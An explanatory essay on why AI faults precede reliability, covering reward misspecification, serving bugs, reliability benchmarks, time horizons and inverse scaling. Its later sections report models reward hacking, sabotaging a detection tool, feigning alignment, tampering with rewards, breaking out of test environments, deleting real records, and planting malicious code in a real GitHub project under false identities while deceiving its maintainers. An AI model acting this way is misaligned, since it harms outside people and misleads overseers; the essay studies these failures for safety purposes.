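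An invented example shows how this can happen without a mistake in any single signal. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering reply scores half a point lower overall (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5). Raising their share to 50% puts it half a point ahead, so a moderate change in weighting can reverse which kind of reply the model learns to give.

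OpenAI tested the update before launch, and its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The first sign of a problem came from expert testers, some of whom said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back after those remarks, but went ahead because the trial users were happy.

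The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on that part of the trial. The copied summaries posed the same problem on a far smaller scale.

Models trained for coding and other agent work usually get their reward from an environment, which combines a task with a simulated setting and a way of scoring the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changes to them for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Automated monitors had already caught some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed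 the warnings as false alarms. Fortune (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed to their training environments as a source of that year's incidents in which models got into outside computer systems.

### Generalisation beyond the training examples

Even a correct reward and correct data don't determine what a model will do in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known video game example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. It kept collecting coins, so testing it on more levels of the same design would have seemed to confirm its success. Researchers could only tell whether it was aiming for the coin or for the right-hand end by putting the coin somewhere else.

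OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces such a fault in a commercial product, a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the investigation. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't look alarming. OpenAI found the cause only some months later, after the habit had become more obvious in GPT-5.4.

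Mentions of goblins were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. These replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. The reward for the Nerdy style favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

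OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers given without that personality. Some of the model's answers, including some that mentioned goblins, then became training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too, so the company added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool.

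The goblins were a very mild fault, but the way they spread is less reassuring. The behaviour appeared outside the conditions in which OpenAI had rewarded it and passed from one model to the next, yet no evaluation score had fallen and no training measurement had jumped. Anthropic saw a similar spread in February 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview began to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff noticed during training and went back to a version from three days earlier, which is the kind of early detection the conjecture depends on.

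### The software that serves the model

A sound model can still give bad answers if the software that runs it is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August in how the company spread its traffic made matters worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Engineers released a fix on 4 September.
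- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A few people who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic gave no percentage, and reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Missing words.** New code in late August triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for one model and suspected it for two others, and reversed the change in steps on 4 and 12 September.

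About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A fault that is rare per request can therefore affect a large share of users. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. In practice, a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users were affected much more than others.

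Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these first signs from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

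Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some output by hand and tries the change on a small group. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

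The compiler bug had an even longer history. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable word disappeared under certain settings, and they wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround, which had been masking a second bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so Avižienis and colleagues would call it an elusive fault.

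Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Some months later, in March and April 2026, three further changes made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was meant to delete old reasoning notes once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted them again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. Anthropic didn't find the bug through human or automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, or its own staff's use of the product. The bug was live for 15 days, and the first sign of it was again complaints from users. Another change, an instruction to write shorter replies, went through weeks of testing with no drop in scores. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a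 3% drop.

### Why learned systems fail silently

Training partly compensates for defects. Suppose a simple model predicts a quantity as *w* · *x*, where the correct weight *w* is 3, and a bug in the data code halves every *x*. Training will settle on a weight of 6, and the predictions will be as good as before. The bug will show only when another program gives the model the true *x* and the prediction is double what it should be. A large model's weights can adjust in the same way. Redwood Research warns that the general pressure in training to look good can make many problems hard to notice, though they may still harm behaviour.

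Some defects, such as a bug that scrambles one label in twenty, destroy information, and training can't fully make up for the loss. The model ends up somewhat worse than it should have been, but nobody knows what its correct score would have been. A programmer who writes a sorting routine, by contrast, knows what the output should be.

Fluent output also hides errors, because people are used to treating clumsy writing as a sign of careless work. Faults that enter after pretraining usually leave a language model's ability to write natural prose intact, so readers don't get that sign. In the GPT-2 experiments, a version trained on human-written summaries produced smooth paraphrases that often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries of Reddit posts and found only 8 accurate.

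Average scores can hide rare errors because a small drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a serving bug lowers this to 70% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.08 percentage points. A developer would need roughly two million questions before the change and two million after it to detect that drop at about two standard errors. If the bug affects 16% of requests, as in the worst hour of August 2025, about 5,000 questions each time would be enough. Both estimates assume that the test questions pass through the faulty servers.

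Tests for specific errors can catch faults that hardly change the average. For example, Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters, which can reveal a corrupted reply, before it releases a change. But someone has to think of the error before they can test for it, and that usually happens after the error has occurred.

### How visible the faults were

The evidence here supports the visibility claim fairly well if it means only that early faults give some sign. Testers felt that GPT-4o was off, users complained about Claude, and a researcher spotted the goblins, all before the standard tests detected a problem. But the claim also requires somebody to recognise the sign in time, and that took days for GPT-4o, weeks for Claude's serving bugs and months for the goblins.

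It isn't obvious that the companies should have paid more attention, because a popular service receives complaints all the time and most of them don't point to a new fault. OpenAI had to weigh a vague unease against good metrics, and many sensible managers would have trusted the metrics. The case of the training environments is harder to excuse, because the monitors had flagged the right ones and people overruled them.

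The public faults were also unusually easy to find, because they were mild and a very large number of people used the products. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, or only when an agent has access to something dangerous, would produce no wave of complaints for engineers to investigate, and its first visible failure could be severe.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because they include only faults that someone found. The error that exposed reasoning notes to the reward function affected three models before Anthropic reported it, and users could not have seen it. We don't know how many similar faults remain in systems now in use, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of early faults developers notice.

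## How far reliability lags behind capability

Repeated tests are a better guide to how often learned systems fail than the faults companies have disclosed. If these systems do malfunction before becoming reliable, they should be able to do a task some of the time well before they can do it every time. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this, but their results differ on how large the lag is and whether it is shrinking.

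### Two years of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* first appeared in February 2026, and its conference version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent does customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

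The team ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where possible. They also rephrased the instructions, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of its data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. They computed 12 measures from these runs and grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

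Progress was uneven across the dimensions. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than before, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is what a user needs to decide which answers to check. The most capable models broke the airline's rules least often. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

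Consistency sometimes fell as models got larger, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. Another possible explanation is their consistency formula, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. A model scores 0.64 if it succeeds at a task 10% or 90% of the time, and less anywhere in between. A model that gradually improves from 10% to 90% therefore becomes less consistent before it becomes more consistent, even though it fails less often at every stage. So lower consistency in a larger model doesn't mean that it has more faults.

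### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A later paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on much simpler tasks. It used 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, colours or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers, who work at Google, asked each model every question six times. They then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, that is, get 16 out of 16 right.

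The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table's last column shows what the strict score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
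| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Much of the drop between the first two columns is compounding, since an error is more likely in 16 attempts than in one. The actual strict scores are well above the last column because failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Failure on one question was also a weak predictor of results on the other three in its family. When a leading model failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on one question and answered the rest correctly every time, which makes it hard to argue that the model lacked the ability being tested.

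These results are weaker evidence of a growing lag than Rabanser's. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, both error rates roughly halved, with single-try errors falling from 14.3% to 6.6% and strict failures from 50.3% to 26.3%. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, strict failures fell faster than single-try errors. Bigger models weren't always steadier. Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon scored 80.5%, above the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though the margins of error overlap.

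The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It doesn't show that people are more reliable, either. Four people each tried the original question in every family and were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. On 50 of the 136 questions, one of the four made a mistake. People and models found different things hard. People were worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Someone who judges a model by which tasks a person would find easy will therefore trust it on the wrong tasks.

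### The time horizon

METR measures how capable AI agents are on longer work by their time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals to attempt a range of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is one half. Task length is measured in human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

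The horizon has grown quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. By early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that number literally, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

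METR has since added longer tasks, and it published new results in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 7 to 10 hours at 80%.

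### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for converting a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord supposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute of human working time. One reason to expect this is that a longer task has more steps, any of which can end the attempt. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is then

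P(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives T₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts:

- about 5 hours at 80%;
- 1 hour 11 minutes at 95%;
- 14 minutes at 99%;
- 83 seconds at 99.9%.

On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two days would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

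The model also implies a lag in calendar time. To reach the present 50% horizon, the 80% horizon must double 1.6 times and the 99% horizon 6.1 times. If all horizons double every 3.6 months, this would take about 6 and 22 months, respectively. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, it would take 11 months and three and a half years. METR found nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons (207 and 204 days), which supports treating the lag as a fixed number of doublings. Faster progress would then shorten the period in which a system is useful but unreliable, leaving less time to learn from its failures.

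### Where the model goes wrong

AI agents' time horizons at high success rates are shorter than a constant hazard implies. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR measured between a quarter and a sixth. For GPT-5, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. Ord has since given up the constant hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a later analysis in which Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which amounts to replacing *t*/T₅₀ with (*t*/T₅₀)^κ. A κ of 1 gives the constant hazard, and a lower κ means that the hazard seems to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In the 16-hour example, the 99% horizon drops from 14 minutes to about 9 with κ at 0.9, and to 50 seconds with κ at 0.6.

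Zhao shows that the curve can't establish that an agent becomes safer after surviving the start of a task, because the tasks differ. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent and half are easy, each with its own constant hazard. Failures on the hard tasks pull the curve down at short lengths, and the easy tasks keep it up at long ones. The combined curve looks like a falling hazard even though the hazard is constant in every task.

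Repeated runs can help distinguish between the two explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, four runs of a ten-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally tricky 40-minute task. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. This holds however much the tasks differ, provided the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which this length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Under these assumptions, the hazard rises with length.

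The rise need not come from agents getting worse as they work. Zhao ran four experiments with two openly available models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check individually. When he asked for twice as many steps, accuracy fell on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. An agent that performs a step well in isolation may therefore be less reliable at that step within a larger task, and tests of short tasks will miss the difference.

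In METR's data, GPT-5's reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could already rely on it for those. In practice this is hard to know, because agents are bad at identifying which of their own answers are wrong.

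For very short tasks, it is uncertain how AI success rates vary with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If so, splitting a half-hour job into two-minute pieces would barely raise the chance of success on each piece, and an agent would have to succeed on all of them. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 98%.

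Even the 50% time horizons are uncertain, though their growth rate is better established. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

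AI models succeed at work outside the benchmarks much later than at benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated using METR's approach with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the benchmark figures from an index of general capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but errors in measuring how long the tasks take people could hardly explain such large gaps. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

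### Faults that grow before they shrink

So far, reliability has improved along with capability but lagged behind it. But some faults get worse as models improve, a pattern called inverse scaling. Lin, Hilton and Evans reported an early case in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common myths. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. Larger models were better at imitating human writing, including its myths.

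*Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 tasks on which larger models did worse, the winners of a prize contest launched in 2022. In one, the model was told to end a famous quotation with a word other than the usual one. Larger models had memorised the quotation more firmly and were more likely to give the usual word anyway.

Most of these trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tried the same 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. Performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, forming a U-shaped curve, and rose on the last. Their explanation is that each U-shaped task contains an easier, misleading task. Small models can do neither and guess, medium-sized models do the misleading task, and large models can tell the two apart.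 On a prize task about whether a bet had been worth taking, earlier models had increasingly judged by whether the bet won, but GPT-4 got it right.

U-shaped scaling fits the conjecture's claim that faults precede reliability, but it weakens the hope that small systems will reveal the faults of larger ones. A developer who tested only the small model would see random guessing and no sign of the medium model's systematic error. One who tested both would see performance worsen with size and couldn't tell whether a larger model would do better.

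In the more recent *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models were less accurate when they reasoned for longer before answering. Some were trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers, which distracted Claude models more as their reasoning got longer. On ordinary easy questions, longer reasoning usually improves accuracy. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, it raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score from 35.3% to 67.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon's from 63.1% to 80.5%, though it helped little on questions about images.

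In 8% of the wrong answers in the exam, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. These errors resemble those in the quotation task, and this kind of error has persisted through several generations of much larger models.

### Random and systematic failures

The kind of failure that remains in a capable system matters as well as the number. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, asks whether more capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The study relies on a standard result in statistics. If a model answers the same question many times, its average squared error splits into two parts:

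error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose answers scatter evenly around the correct answer has an incoherence of 1.

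Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to exam questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its failures became. The effect of size was mixed, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it dependably. The researchers expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

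This would fit the conjecture, because erratic failures tend to show up in repeated tests and don't require the system to wait for the right moment. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance from 0.04 to 0.02. The model is less erratic and its total error falls from 0.08 to 0.03, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

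It is also hard to infer a model's aims from this measure. A coding agent that always tries to make the tests pass might solve the problem honestly on one run, delete a test on another, and on a third write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Much of its error would count as variance, although its aim never changed. Most of the study's tasks also gave models little opportunity to show faulty aims, so finding mainly random errors there doesn't make such aims unlikely.

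Humanity's First Exam suggests, by contrast, that errors become more persistent as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of its single answers wrong and would be expected to fail 2.1% of questions on all four attempts, so nearly all its errors were persistent. For the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 31.3% and 16.4%, so only about half its errors were persistent. The exam doesn't distinguish one repeated wrong answer from several different ones, and most of the errors concerned images. Still, if random errors disappear first, repeating the same tests will find fewer and fewer of the remaining faults, and testers will need new questions.

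## How small faults lead to severe failures

Most of the failures in these tests were harmless, such as a model miscounting coffee mugs. But a fault that does little damage today can cause severe failures later. Developers may train harder on a reward that is slightly wrong, or an agent may build many hours of work on an early mistake. People may give a system more permissions and use it far more often. A bad habit learned on one kind of task may also spread to others. Several of these factors seem to have combined in July 2026, when a model attacked a real software project during a British government test.

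### Stronger optimisation of a flawed reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too heavily against an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. At first, both the smaller model's score and the large model's score rose. With further optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

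The decline followed a simple formula. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which measures how far training has moved the model. One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in the true score was close to

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at *d* = 5, where the gain is 2.5, and by *d* = 10 the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with β log *d* in place of β*d*. Larger reward models let the true score climb higher before it fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found a similar rise and fall in training methods that do without a separate reward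 model.

Developers can handle a gradual decline by periodically asking people to rate the model's work and stopping when the ratings drop. A sudden change is harder to deal with. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks to control a simulated car that was joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks merged normally, but larger ones stopped the car before it could merge, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never finished its journey.

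The reward was equally wrong for every network, but only the larger ones exploited it, so tests of the smaller ones would have shown sensible driving. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of such jumps among the limitations of its assessment, noting that a model's capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

### Errors that build on one another

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and their failures can be worse, because each step relies on earlier ones. Suppose an agent makes a wrong assumption and has a 10% chance of noticing it at each later step. It will take 10 steps on average to notice. If the chance is only 1%, it will take 100 steps on average, and all the work done in those steps may depend on the mistake.

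Errors can become harder to notice as a task goes on. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary presents a guess as a fact, the agent may no longer have the evidence needed to catch the mistake.

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It almost never questioned this assumption and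 went on to download user data in bulk and delete records.

The model attacked the same company in four separate runs, so this was more than an isolated slip. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from a single assumption the model failed to check.

### Wider permissions and use

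A system can become less likely to fail and still cause more severe failures. The number of severe failures a day is the number of actions, times the share of actions that fail, times the share of failures that are severe. The figures in this table are invented:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Share of actions that fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
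| Failures a day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures that are severe | 0.1% | 1% |
| Severe failures a day | 1 | 100 |

Each action is now ten times less likely to fail, yet there are 100 times as many severe failures. The chance that any one action causes a severe failure is one in a million in both columns, because the lower failure rate exactly offsets the larger share of failures that are severe. The whole increase therefore comes from heavier use. To keep severe failures at one a day, the developers would have to cut the overall failure rate to one in a million.

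Severe failures also become a larger share of all failures. At first about one in 1,000 is severe, so engineers will probably see many mild failures before a severe one. Later one in 100 is severe, so they get fewer warnings.

A larger share of failures are severe when people give a system more power to do damage. A model that only suggests commands to a programmer can make the same mistake as one that runs them on a live server, but the programmer may catch it before running the command. People tend to extend permissions after a system has behaved well, so the share of failures that are severe often rises just as the failure rate falls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should therefore depend less on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions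 about what to permit.

### Narrow habits that spread

OpenAI's goblins showed that a harmless habit can spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. Harmful habits can spread too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed aims or values in conflict with those its developers intended. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

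Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The security flaws were identical, so the effect depended on what writing them implied about the assistant. Another model, trained to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase, gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so ordinary tests would have missed the fault.

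No company would deliberately train a product on such examples, but companies do sometimes reward cheating by accident. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic researchers in November, tested whether accidental rewards could have the same effect. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats.

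As the model learned to cheat, its results got worse on every test of misalignment, though training had not rewarded the misaligned behaviour these tests measure. When researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

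In one comparison, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. As with the insecure code, the broader damage depended much more on what the act meant in context than on the act itself. This makes it hard to use a list of observed cheats to judge how far a fault has spread.

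The study was limited because the researchers taught the models how to cheat and chose environments where cheating would work. They also thought the resulting models were not yet dangerous, because their bad behaviour was easy to detect.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a test closer to ordinary training. Its researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments where models had cheated during training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did nothing as bad in the same cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several public Claude models.

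A normal training run contains a much smaller proportion of such environments, so the experiment doesn't show that a few flawed ones would have the same effect. Anthropic also thinks misalignment has other causes. But both experiments suggest that developers who find a model cheating on coding tests should treat the cheating as a possible early form of something worse.

### The attack on a software project

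The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some models it was testing between 25 and 28 July 2026 acted against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed the month before.

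AISI had left internet access on so the models could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do at their best. In 10 runs, it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended way into the network off limits. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code in a project there that belonged to developers unconnected with the test, expecting the machine to download it.

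Mythos 5 opened an account under a false identity, submitted the code and emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the code in a safe environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The model then used another false identity to vouch for the change. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainers never accepted the change, and the model was still pressing them when the run ended at its text limit.

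AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no evidence of real-world harm. The incident still counts as a severe failure here, because the code could have reached the project's users if people outside the test had been less careful. AISI concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

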